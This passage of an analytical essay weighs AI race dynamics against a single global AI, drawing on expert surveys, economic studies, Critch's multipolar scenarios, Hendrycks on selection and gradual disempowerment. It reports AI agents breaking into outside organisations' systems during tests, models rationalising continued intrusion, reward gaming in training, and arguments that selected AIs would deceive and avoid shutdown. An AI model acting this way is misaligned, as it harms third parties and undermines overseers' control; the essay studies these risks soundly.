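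OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown. First, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. Second, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. Under the 2025 framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. An incident therefore forced part of the slowdown, and the rest followed from a warning about Astra and a rule that OpenAI had written for itself. This is some evidence that a company can follow a voluntary rule while competing with others.

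But the slowdown was limited. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that it fell well short of a development freeze. OpenAI mentioned great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, whereas a common rule in Gan's model would slow the labs down by years.

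Anthropic's record is more useful for separating foresight from reaction, because some of its restraint came before it knew of any incident. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said that in February it had discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments, the tasks on which models practise, for about a month. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic had announced at about the same time that it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns.

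After disclosing three incidents in July, Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

So neither company waited for every rival to stop before it slowed down. But much of this caution also served the company's own interests. Anthropic strengthened its security partly because Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and a model that cheats in training may be a worse product. A developer in a race can still take precautions that benefit it at least as much as they set it back. The race models are about precautions that mostly benefit outsiders and cause the developer to lose its lead. A pause of a few weeks, while a main rival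 is also pausing, is a weak test of whether developers would take those.

Having a rival may even have helped Anthropic find the three incidents. It began its July investigation because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. A sole developer could have learned only from its own mistakes. This benefit depends on disclosure, though, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident involving its agents.

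People in both companies also asked for outside constraints. An open letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", called on the American government to pace AI development. Its signatories included some of Anthropic's senior leaders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki later wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic says it already paces its own development, but it distinguishes this from pacing across the field, which needs government and industry to coordinate. Amodei's September essay called for pacing across the field.

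These statements fit a trust dilemma, in which developers prefer to be careful if others are careful too. But they are weak evidence of sincerity, because a signature doesn't commit a company to anything, and an established company may gain from rules that hold back newcomers. Those who complained that the companies were forming a cartel suspected this motive. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November is better evidence, since it holds back Anthropic's own product, but a company could accept a delay that short without expecting to lose its place.

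### Why models reached outside systems

The incidents that led to these pauses are the clearest cases so far of advanced models causing trouble outside the laboratory. Anthropic has described four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Competition, human error and the models' own behaviour may each have contributed.

The models got out because of a simple configuration error. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and admits that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence.

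Error doesn't fully explain the incidents, because a model that finds an open connection doesn't have to attack anybody. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers restarted one model, Mythos 5, from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

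In a fifth case, a mistaken connection can't have been the cause, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own test. The model took a series of unauthorised actions.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of one incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer Anthropic models were in about 30%. Anthropic treats these figures cautiously because the setting was in fact a simulation. All three models came from one developer in the same competitive market within months of each other, so rivalry explains the difference between them poorly, and training is a more likely cause.

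Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It misbehaved less before this training. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can produce this kind of conduct, although Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in the real incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has also pointed to its training environments as a source of the problem.

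Rivalry may have contributed one step earlier. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. During the April freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults. Some had stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which could happen in any organisation, but the pace of production looks like the behaviour that the race models predict.

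Whether competition is to blame depends on why Anthropic was moving so fast, which the company did not explain. It may have feared falling behind OpenAI. It may also have wanted to sell a better product sooner, or to bring forward the benefits it expects from AI, and a monopolist could want either of those things. In Gan's model, even a lone lab loses by waiting. The evidence links haste to unchecked training, and unchecked training to misconduct in simulations, but nobody has established that competition caused the haste.

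Company reports are unlikely to settle this, since few companies would volunteer that they had cut corners to beat a rival. Outside investigators might do better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. If they told METR that Anthropic had brought a deadline forward because of a competitor's release, that would be the kind of evidence missing so far.

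### What experts expect, and how people play

Experts rank competition near the top of the list of AI dangers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from many countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's responses, and could then revise their answers. From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated the severity of those within their expertise from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

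"Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 for severity, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if nobody did more to reduce AI risks. Power centralisation, the concentration of power and wealth among those who control AI, scored 3.47, and the experts gave it an 18.0% chance of leading to catastrophe.

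When the experts imagined pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the two risks, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition fell to about 7%, while their estimate for power centralisation fell only to 11%. A single global AI would reduce the first risk and might well increase the second, so by these estimates it would replace the danger that is easier to reduce with the one that is harder. This conclusion is tentative, because the uncertainty ranges for the initial estimates overlap and the experts may have imagined quite different efforts.

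The figures are also forecasts of harm, so they can't show what has caused harm already. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief. The 16.6% also doesn't measure competition's share of all AI danger. The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, so any resulting catastrophe might happen through a cyberattack or a dangerous capability, which the survey listed separately. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, avoid this overlap by classing race dynamics as an amplifier, which makes other risks more likely and more severe. That seems the better description, and it implies that removing the race would reduce each risk without eliminating it.

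Role-playing exercises provide a different kind of evidence, because people in them make decisions instead of estimating probabilities. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise run over four years. Players act as governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. The facilitators repeatedly saw races destabilise the game. They also saw unexpected crises change the course of events, and players negotiate international agreements that proved hard to keep robust.

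That last pattern resembles the summer of 2026, when incidents did more to slow development than any earlier appeal had. But the exercises are limited as evidence about causes. The designers built the game to explore AI races, so it is unsurprising that players raced. The findings come from the facilitators' experience, and no comparison group played the same scenario with only one developer. Co-author Alexander Saeri also led the Delphi study, so the two sources are not fully independent. The exercises are better evidence that sensible people can persuade themselves to race than of how often real leaders will do so.

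### Vehicle inspectors and hospitals

Other industries have had competition for much longer than AI, and economists can compare places with more and less of it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed. Motorists want to pass and avoid repair bills, so facilities could win business by being illegally lenient, which harmed everyone who breathed the exhaust.

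Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper found the opposite effect in English hospitals in *Death by Market Power* (2013). A 2006 reform gave patients more choice of hospital, with prices fixed by the government. The economists compared areas with several hospitals within reach to areas with few, before and after the reform. Death rates fell further where patients had more hospitals within reach, and hospitals there did not spend more per patient. One of the measures was deaths from heart attacks. Ambulances usually take heart attack patients to the nearest hospital, so healthier patients choosing better hospitals is unlikely to explain the result.

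The results differ because of what customers in each market want and can see. Patients and the doctors who refer them want good care, and they can learn something about which hospitals provide it. Motorists could also see what they were getting, but they wanted leniency. Competition gave both groups more of what they wanted, which matched the public interest only in the hospitals. The number of competitors can't explain the difference, and neither can price competition, which was restricted in both markets.

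AI products have some qualities of each kind. A business that uses an AI model to write software wants code that works and soon notices when it doesn't, so competition should make models more reliable for such tasks. A sole supplier would have less reason to improve them, like a hospital with no other within reach. Protection against misuse is closer to the emissions test. Most customers will never try to make a biological weapon and gain almost nothing themselves from safeguards that stop somebody else, but they notice when a model refuses a harmless request. Customers are even less able to judge how well a company checks its training environments, because the checking happens inside the company before there is a product to buy.

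The harms that customers respond to can change. A bank may well refuse to buy from a developer whose models have broken into other companies' systems, and disclosure of the 2026 incidents gave customers information they had lacked. But customers can respond only to harm that is public and threatens them too, so competition for customers will do little to prevent a catastrophe that no smaller incident of the same kind has preceded.

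The emissions study applies more closely to AI auditors than to AI developers, because motorists chose and paid the facilities that inspected their vehicles. If AI companies choose their own auditors, the auditors may compete by being lenient, even if only two or three AI companies remain. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's own governance, has had the power to approve its choice of reviewers. This makes the reviewer somewhat more independent of the managers under review, but less so than if a regulator assigned the reviewer and the company could not switch to another.

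## Can many AI systems do harm that none of their owners wants?

AI systems could still do harm even if every developer passed an honest audit and every company, bank and army bought AI that served it faithfully. The trading programs and missile batteries in the first section did their damage while doing exactly what their owners asked. Those disasters took minutes at most. Much of the writing on competition among deployed systems concerns a slower disaster, in which AIs compete for years and people gradually lose their influence over the result.

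### Critch's automated companies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told the best-known story of such harm in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story begins with rival technology firms selling software that studies a company's finances, work and staff, then recommends more profitable decisions.

1. Managers discover that the software can do almost all of their work. Companies that are slow to adopt it fall behind, which puts pressure on the rest.
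2. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than others, and they increasingly trade with each other. Between them they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until they need nothing from any company outside the group. Critch calls the group the "production web".
3. One of these companies develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of the companies, who leave with generous payoffs.
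4. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Even the directors can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies either, because competition law looks at whether consumers benefit, and they do.
5. People eventually agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

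Critch then retells the story with software replacing engineers before it replaces managers, and it ends the same way. In a third version, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries then either follow or lose influence.

He calls a process like this robust, because it tends to continue when somebody interferes with one part of it, and agent-agnostic, because it doesn't much matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and different people can lead at different times. The easiest way to keep one person out of the restaurant may be to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else.

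This is why Critch thinks it isn't enough to align each AI with its owner. A company that refused to cut people out of its decisions would lose business to companies that did cut them out, and the production web would grow without it. He wants AIs that strongly prefer not to marginalise people, and he wants to reduce the competitive pressure. He considers both arguably necessary.

Critch accepts that a single AI could also cover the Earth in factories, but he thinks this is more likely where competition favours whoever produces fastest. In the discussion below the post, he estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a world takeover by a single power. He made these estimates in 2021 and gave no calculation for them.

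A reviewer who admired the post was unconvinced by its assumption that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a change they dislike. Both would slow the process the post describes, and people could do far more about it if it took fifty years instead of five.

### Would faithful AIs warn their owners?

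Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied below the post that the story works only if the AIs are unfaithful to their owners. By the end, shareholders are dying for lack of water while their companies are busy building factories. An AI manager that served the shareholders, he argued, would put the same effort into securing water. Long before then, it would have told the board where things were heading and sought people's help in avoiding an outcome that was bad for everyone the companies were meant to serve. In his view, the AIs in the story know they could do much better by their owners and don't care. He regarded that as ordinary misalignment, which researchers were already trying to prevent.

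Critch answered by describing how a board might give up its chance to be warned. At first the directors meet their automated manager regularly and correct its course. But the meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the manager to hold fewer. It warns them that it will then follow their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead because their competitors have already done the same. Every board would like all the boards to stop cutting meetings, but none can arrange it. This is the prisoner's dilemma described in the first section, and the meetings are the precaution each company gives up. At each step the manager does what its directors ask in response to their rivals, but the directors still end up with a company they don't want.

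Christiano disagreed, replying that an AI is misaligned if it behaves well only when somebody has time to check. Another participant suggested that the two men disagreed about how much work checking takes. In this participant's view, if one team can do it in a couple of days, the AI was nearly aligned to begin with, and competition is to blame when the company skips the check. If checking takes a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was never close to aligned.

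Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and argues that small shortfalls compound. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 becomes practically zero. Even after 10,000 multiplications, only about 37% is left. But errors accumulate like this only if each one builds on the last and nobody corrects them, so the arithmetic is mainly a reason to keep the meetings where errors can be corrected.

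They also disagreed about how much a company gains by neglecting people. Christiano thought that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost too little to matter. He imagined somebody who saves 95% of his income in a world where the average is 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third. Either way, the saver is thousands of times richer than before, and has spent 5% of his income on things other than growth, compared with the average person's 1%.

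Critch was more worried about the early years. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Within one of them, a group that cares only about efficient business gains influence too slowly to alarm anyone. The group makes that culture more productive, and the other culture copies its methods to keep up. Christiano asked why this group would win, when people who care about human welfare can also invest patiently and run efficient companies. Critch answered that it's easier to make deals about a simple aim, such as producing more, than about a complicated one, such as safeguarding human values. But Christiano pointed out that companies competing for profit don't give up profit to help each other produce. It therefore remains unclear where the group's advantage would come from.

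Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would do nothing. A handful of major powers control most of the world's economy, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much less than human extinction. He argued that if honest AI advisers told these powers they were all about to die, there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement, and they could enforce it. He made an exception for a world in which AI lets tiny firms or countries match the major powers before those powers can stop them.

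Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument about extinction, because an AI that served its owners would probably warn them before letting them die. Their reply is weaker against a milder outcome in which nobody dies and each board is fairly satisfied. They also assume that a warning leads to action. The heads of the leading AI companies have warned governments and each other about AI for years, and by late 2026 this had led to pauses lasting only weeks. An automated manager's warning might be more specific, but the directors it warned would still face rivals who hadn't stopped.

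### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

War gives the owners of faithful AIs much less time to act on a warning. Critch imagines two countries that each use AI to watch the other's weapons and set it to retaliate with everything they have if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but everyone still dies because the faulty system gives them false information and they have public orders to retaliate. More reliable detectors would make such a war less likely, but the danger would remain as long as each side relied on threatening the other with annihilation.

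One participant in the discussion described how this could happen even if the AIs were mostly faithful. Each side's AI overestimates its own skill at military strategy and sincerely advises its government to commit to automatic retaliation, and the government agrees. When something triggers the commitment, the fighting moves too fast for anyone to intervene, or the leaders decide that their AI is still their best hope. Another participant doubted that an AI powerful enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons would be so bad at forecasting the danger. The first participant thought leaders might trust it anyway because it had done well at other tasks, especially if they were rushing to deploy it before a rival did.

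In these stories the two sides want different things and fail to reach a deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls this conflict and distinguishes it from two other kinds of failure. In miscoordination, the AIs want the same thing but fail to act together, as when two self-driving cars both try to avoid a crash and swerve into each other. In collusion, they cooperate at somebody else's expense. For example, the pricing programs of two rival shops might learn to keep prices high without either shop asking for it. The paper also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including selection pressures and the difficulty of making believable commitments. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) similarly separates failures in how agents interact from failures in the practices meant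 to govern them.

Removing rivals would affect the three kinds of failure differently. It would prevent conflict between AIs, provided that the one remaining AI had a single set of aims. It would make miscoordination easier to avoid, since one developer could give every copy the same rules. However, the Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that copies of one model may share its blind spots and all make the same mistake at once, which can look like reassuring agreement. Removing rivals would not solve the problem of collusion, which is harmful because the AIs compete too little. Customers harmed when two pricing programs stop competing would have no alternative if there were only one program.

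### Selection among AIs

The companies in Critch's story copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this amounts to natural selection, which doesn't require living things. It requires three conditions:

- **Variation.** Members of the population must differ. AI agents will differ because their users give them different goals and limits. One company may tell its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught.
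- **Retention.** Later members must resemble earlier ones. Companies will copy successful designs, and AIs may eventually copy and modify their own code.
- **Differences in success.** Some variants must spread more than others because of how they differ. An agent that is able to break the law may seldom do so, but it will do better than a law-abiding one whenever it can profit without being caught.

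Hendrycks concludes from these conditions that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, by which he means that they pursue their own interests with little regard for people. They will tend to deceive, seek power and avoid being switched off, even if nobody designs them to. Altruistic AIs built by some developers would not prevent this, because less altruistic ones would outcompete them. The process could also be quick, since millions or billions of generations of AI might pass within one human lifetime.

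The third condition is the weak point, because buyers strongly influence which AIs spread. Farmers have bred docile cattle by not breeding from the dangerous ones. Deceptive AI will spread only if deception is profitable and buyers fail to notice it, much as lenient vehicle inspections spread because they were profitable and motorists didn't mind the leniency. Hendrycks expects buyers to notice less over time, because a company that has checked its AI's work for months or years without finding a mistake will stop checking to save money. That is plausible for routine work, but a few public scandals could lead companies to start checking again.

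How fast selection works depends on the gap between growth rates. Suppose that an unscrupulous type of AI makes up 1% of the population and grows by 10% a period, while the rest grows by 8%. The ratio of other AIs to unscrupulous ones starts at 99 and falls by a factor of 1.10/1.08, or about 1.0185, each period. The unscrupulous type makes up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.08) periods, or about 250. The table gives the result for other growth rates.

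| Growth of the unscrupulous type | Growth of the rest | When the type reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | after about 250 periods |
| 20% | 8% | after about 44 periods |
| 10% | just under 9.6% | after about 1,250 periods |
| 8% | 8% | never; it stays at 1% |
| 7% | 8% | never; it is down to 0.1% after 250 periods |

The third row is based on Christiano's savers. If saving 99% of income produces growth of 10%, saving 95% produces just under 9.6%. Whether Hendrycks or Christiano is right therefore depends largely on whether scruples reduce an AI's growth by a fifth or by a twenty-fifth. It also depends on how long each period lasts. 1,250 periods give people plenty of time to respond if each is a year, but less than three and a half years if each is a day.

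The scrupulous AIs can also lose share without dying out. In the second row, they increase nearly thirtyfold while their share falls from 99% to half. They and the people they serve are worse off only if the two types compete for something fixed, such as land or energy, or if the larger group can dictate to the smaller.

Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unrestrained evolution could eliminate "all forms of being that we care about" while continuing to produce complex and intelligent organisation. A singleton could prevent this by changing which agents within it succeed. The last two rows of the table show the effect of taxing the unscrupulous type. If the tax reduces its growth to 8%, its share stops rising, and a slightly heavier tax makes its share fall. The authority doesn't have to find and destroy every such AI, or replace all AIs with one.

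The tax has to reach nearly everywhere, though. Suppose it holds the type's growth to 8% in nine-tenths of the world, but the type still grows by 10% in the remaining tenth. The untaxed part then starts from 0.1% of the population instead of 1%, and reaches half after about 375 periods instead of 250. A rule that covers 90% of the world delays the outcome but doesn't change it, unless the other 10% is too small or too poor to keep growing. The authority also has to recognise the type it is taxing. That would be hard if the AIs that succeed are the ones that avoid getting caught, because the tax would then favour the best deceivers.

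A single global AI would instead reduce variation, the first condition. Hendrycks describes something close to this in a deliberately optimistic story. One laboratory sells such a good AI at such a reasonable price that others have little reason to build their own. Its researchers are trustworthy and resist being corrupted by power, so nearly all advanced AI is beneficial. He considers the story highly improbable, and it depends as much on the researchers' character as on the lack of competitors.

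### When institutions no longer need people

Selection might turn AIs against people, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to take it from them. They write that economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

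Many farmers, drivers and baristas help to supply a cup of coffee, for example, mostly out of self-interest, because the customer can pay for it. The customer usually has money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national income, and workers have received around 60% of that income for more than a century. If AI does the work instead, people lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

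Governments might also come to depend less on their citizens. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, and little from its citizens' labour, has less reason to let them vote. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to resist losing it in others. For example, they might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of those profits persuading the state and the public to oppose this.

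Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or a basic income while AIs make most economic decisions and economic activity has less and less to do with human needs. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. In the growth example, relative disempowerment corresponds to losing share, and absolute disempowerment to losing something fixed.

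The table below separately lists the causes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, to show the part competition plays. The last column is an inference about a world with a single AI, which they do not examine in these terms.

| Cause | How it works | With a single AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Companies that keep people in charge lose to companies that don't | Weaker, though the AI's customers may still compete |
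| Cheap copying | Copying an AI takes only computing power, while training a person takes years | Remains |
| Gaps in the law | Employers pay taxes and meet safety rules for workers but have few such duties for AI | Remains until the law changes |
| Expected automation | People and companies stop investing in skills that AI will soon have | Remains |
| Government revenue | A state that lives on AI profits depends less on its citizens | Remains, and may become stronger |

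So most of the causes would remain. A sole supplier of AI would still find it cheaper to run a copy than to pay a person, and a student would still hesitate to spend seven years learning a profession that AI was about to take over. Kulveit and colleagues expect that in a competitive world, those who resist automation will be displaced by those who don't. A government or company without rivals could at least keep people in their jobs and accept the cost, but it would have to want to. The people affected would have lost the bargaining power that comes from being needed, and they would face one very powerful supplier instead of many.

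In the past, societies relied on people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. This limited how badly institutions could treat people, though it didn't prevent property seizures, persecution or genocide. The limit would disappear in a fully automated society, whether it had one AI or thousands. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They also think, for reasons similar to Critch's, that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

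### Would people really let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios leave out how people would react. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for treating technology as the main driver of events and society as passive. He writes that both describe feedback that makes the danger worse without allowing for feedback that would limit it.

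Jedlička expects people to form views about AI and act on them, often before its full effects arrive. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to make workers useless could cause strikes, new laws or violence long before it was true. Jedlička calls such a sudden break a "social singularity". His examples of organised resistance include the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI, and opponents have tried to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

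The criticism is fair as far as prediction goes, since people steadily losing power without serious opposition would be unlike most of the history of technology. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance through the state and culture, and they give a reason to think it would weaken. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Hollywood's writers had that power in 2023, but they would have much less if a studio could get equally good scripts from an AI. Jedlička's older examples are not very encouraging either, since he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting.

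Jedlička does not predict a peaceful outcome either. He imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI facing a movement of people it has displaced. He thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

His other main objection is that AI will not spread evenly. The European Union has strict rules and strong protection for workers, China's government keeps tight control of its companies, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects several different futures instead of the "global and permanent" loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Critch's third story shows how this variety might disappear, with strict countries loosening their rules to avoid falling behind. But if a few large regions were able to automate more slowly, their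 citizens would keep some bargaining power, and people elsewhere could see an alternative. A single AI under one worldwide policy would protect those regions from being undercut, but if the policy were wrong, no region would remain as an example of a different one.

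## Would competition continue inside a single AI?

Competition could continue inside a single AI even if it had no outside competitors. People would still have to choose the one worldwide policy it followed, and they might want different things. An organisation would have to build and run the system, and its teams might compete with each other. The work would probably also require a huge number of copies of the AI, which might not all pursue the same goal.

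### One AI with several owners

Suppose two states agree to share one AI instead of racing to build two. They want different things from it, so they must settle how much weight it gives to each of them. The obvious arrangement is to fix the weights at the start, perhaps at half each, and have the AI maximise the weighted total of what the two states want. The economist John Harsanyi showed that Pareto optimal arrangements take this form when everyone agrees on how likely the possible outcomes are. An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no other would be better for one party, by its own estimate, without being worse for the other.

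*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights are generally not efficient when the parties disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

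A robot with fixed weights can't settle this bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, halving it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r). The robot gives Alice the whole cake only if r is at least two thirds, and with that weight it never gives Bob the whole cake, whatever the cake's colour.

An efficient AI must instead use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party. After each observation, it must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to one. If the parties have identical beliefs, their weights never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

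Suppose States A and B each start with a weight of one half, and A gave an event an 80% chance while B gave it 40%. If the event happens, A's figure is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which become two thirds and one third when scaled to add up to one. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.1 and 0.3, which become one quarter and three quarters. Before the result is known, A expects an average weight of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 58%. B's calculation for itself also gives about 58%. Both like the arrangement because each thinks it is the better forecaster.

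They can't both be right, and the one that is wrong may lose nearly all its influence over the world's only AI. If A gave a probability of 80% and B gave 40% to each of ten independent events, and all ten happened, B's weight would fall to about 0.1%. B would have lost that influence because it forecast badly, which is no reason to think that its citizens' interests matter less.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried the rule on a simulated agent crossing a frozen lake. One principal wanted the agent to reach the first of two goals and believed its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed a fifth of its moves would fail because the ice was slippery. When the ice was safe, the agent set off towards the second goal, but after eight successful moves it turned towards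 the first. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and could never recover.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect to gain at each step. On the safe ice, the second principal's expected gain fell sharply once the agent turned. They point out that a party in that position may be tempted to stop cooperating. If a losing state can withdraw and build its own AI, the development race begins again. If it can't, the agreement survives only because the state no longer has the power to break it.

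The theorem also doesn't determine what the starting weights should be. Any starting weights can produce an efficient AI, including one that serves A and ignores B, as Critch acknowledges. The states would have to bargain over the weights, and what each could demand would depend on how well it would do without a deal. A state with an advanced AI programme could demand more, so it would have a reason to continue that programme during the talks or exaggerate its progress. Critch mentions the incentive to exaggerate, and adds that parties might also misreport their beliefs so that the AI's decisions seem to affect them more.

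Somebody would also have to specify what each state wants. State A's ruling party, army and opposition would probably give different answers, and each would have a strong reason to get its own written into the AI. States, and groups within them, would then compete over the AI's objectives and starting weights.

Bargaining over a shared AI would probably be safer than a race, because negotiators gain nothing by skipping safety tests. Critch wanted to make sharing an AI attractive enough that states would not rush to build their own. But he expects difficult bargaining to make separate, hurried projects more likely, and bargaining over influence that might last forever would be very difficult. His theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. In practice, B might suspect that A's 80% estimate came from secret intelligence. B should then change its own estimate,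 or perhaps offer A some control over the AI in return for the information.

### Teams within one project

A project with a single owner still has to divide its computing power. Suppose two teams have rival designs for the next version of the AI, and the project has enough computing power for only one full-size training run. The team with the better early results gets the run and a large say over the new version's objectives, training data and tests. A team that spends two months checking its design for signs of deception may lose to a team that spends those months raising its scores. The two companies in the first section, each with a new model almost ready, were under the same pressure.

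Unlike the companies, the teams share a manager, who can order both to run the checks and refuse the training run to any team that skips them. This is the main advantage of a single project over a race, but it depends on the manager finding out what the teams have done. Each team knows its own design's faults best and has the least reason to report them. A manager who has promised the government a new version by the spring may also not want to ask about them.

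The Armstrong model gives a rough idea of how much a merger might reduce the risk of disaster. In its simplest case, five companies with an enmity of 1 face an 80% risk. If they merge but continue as five competing teams, the risk falls to zero if enmity drops to 0.2, but only to 75% if enmity drops to 0.8. In this model, a merger that keeps all the teams helps only if they come to care less about which of them wins.

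Teams inside a single project might well care less about which of them wins, just as colleagues with shares in the same company all profit from a good product, whoever designed it. But people's careers would still depend on whose design the project chose. A merger of existing rivals, such as the single Western project that the research organisation Forethought has analysed, would also include people who had spent years trying to beat each other. And teams in one project can see each other's results more easily than separate companies can, which raises the risk in some cases of the Armstrong model.

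### Would copies cooperate?

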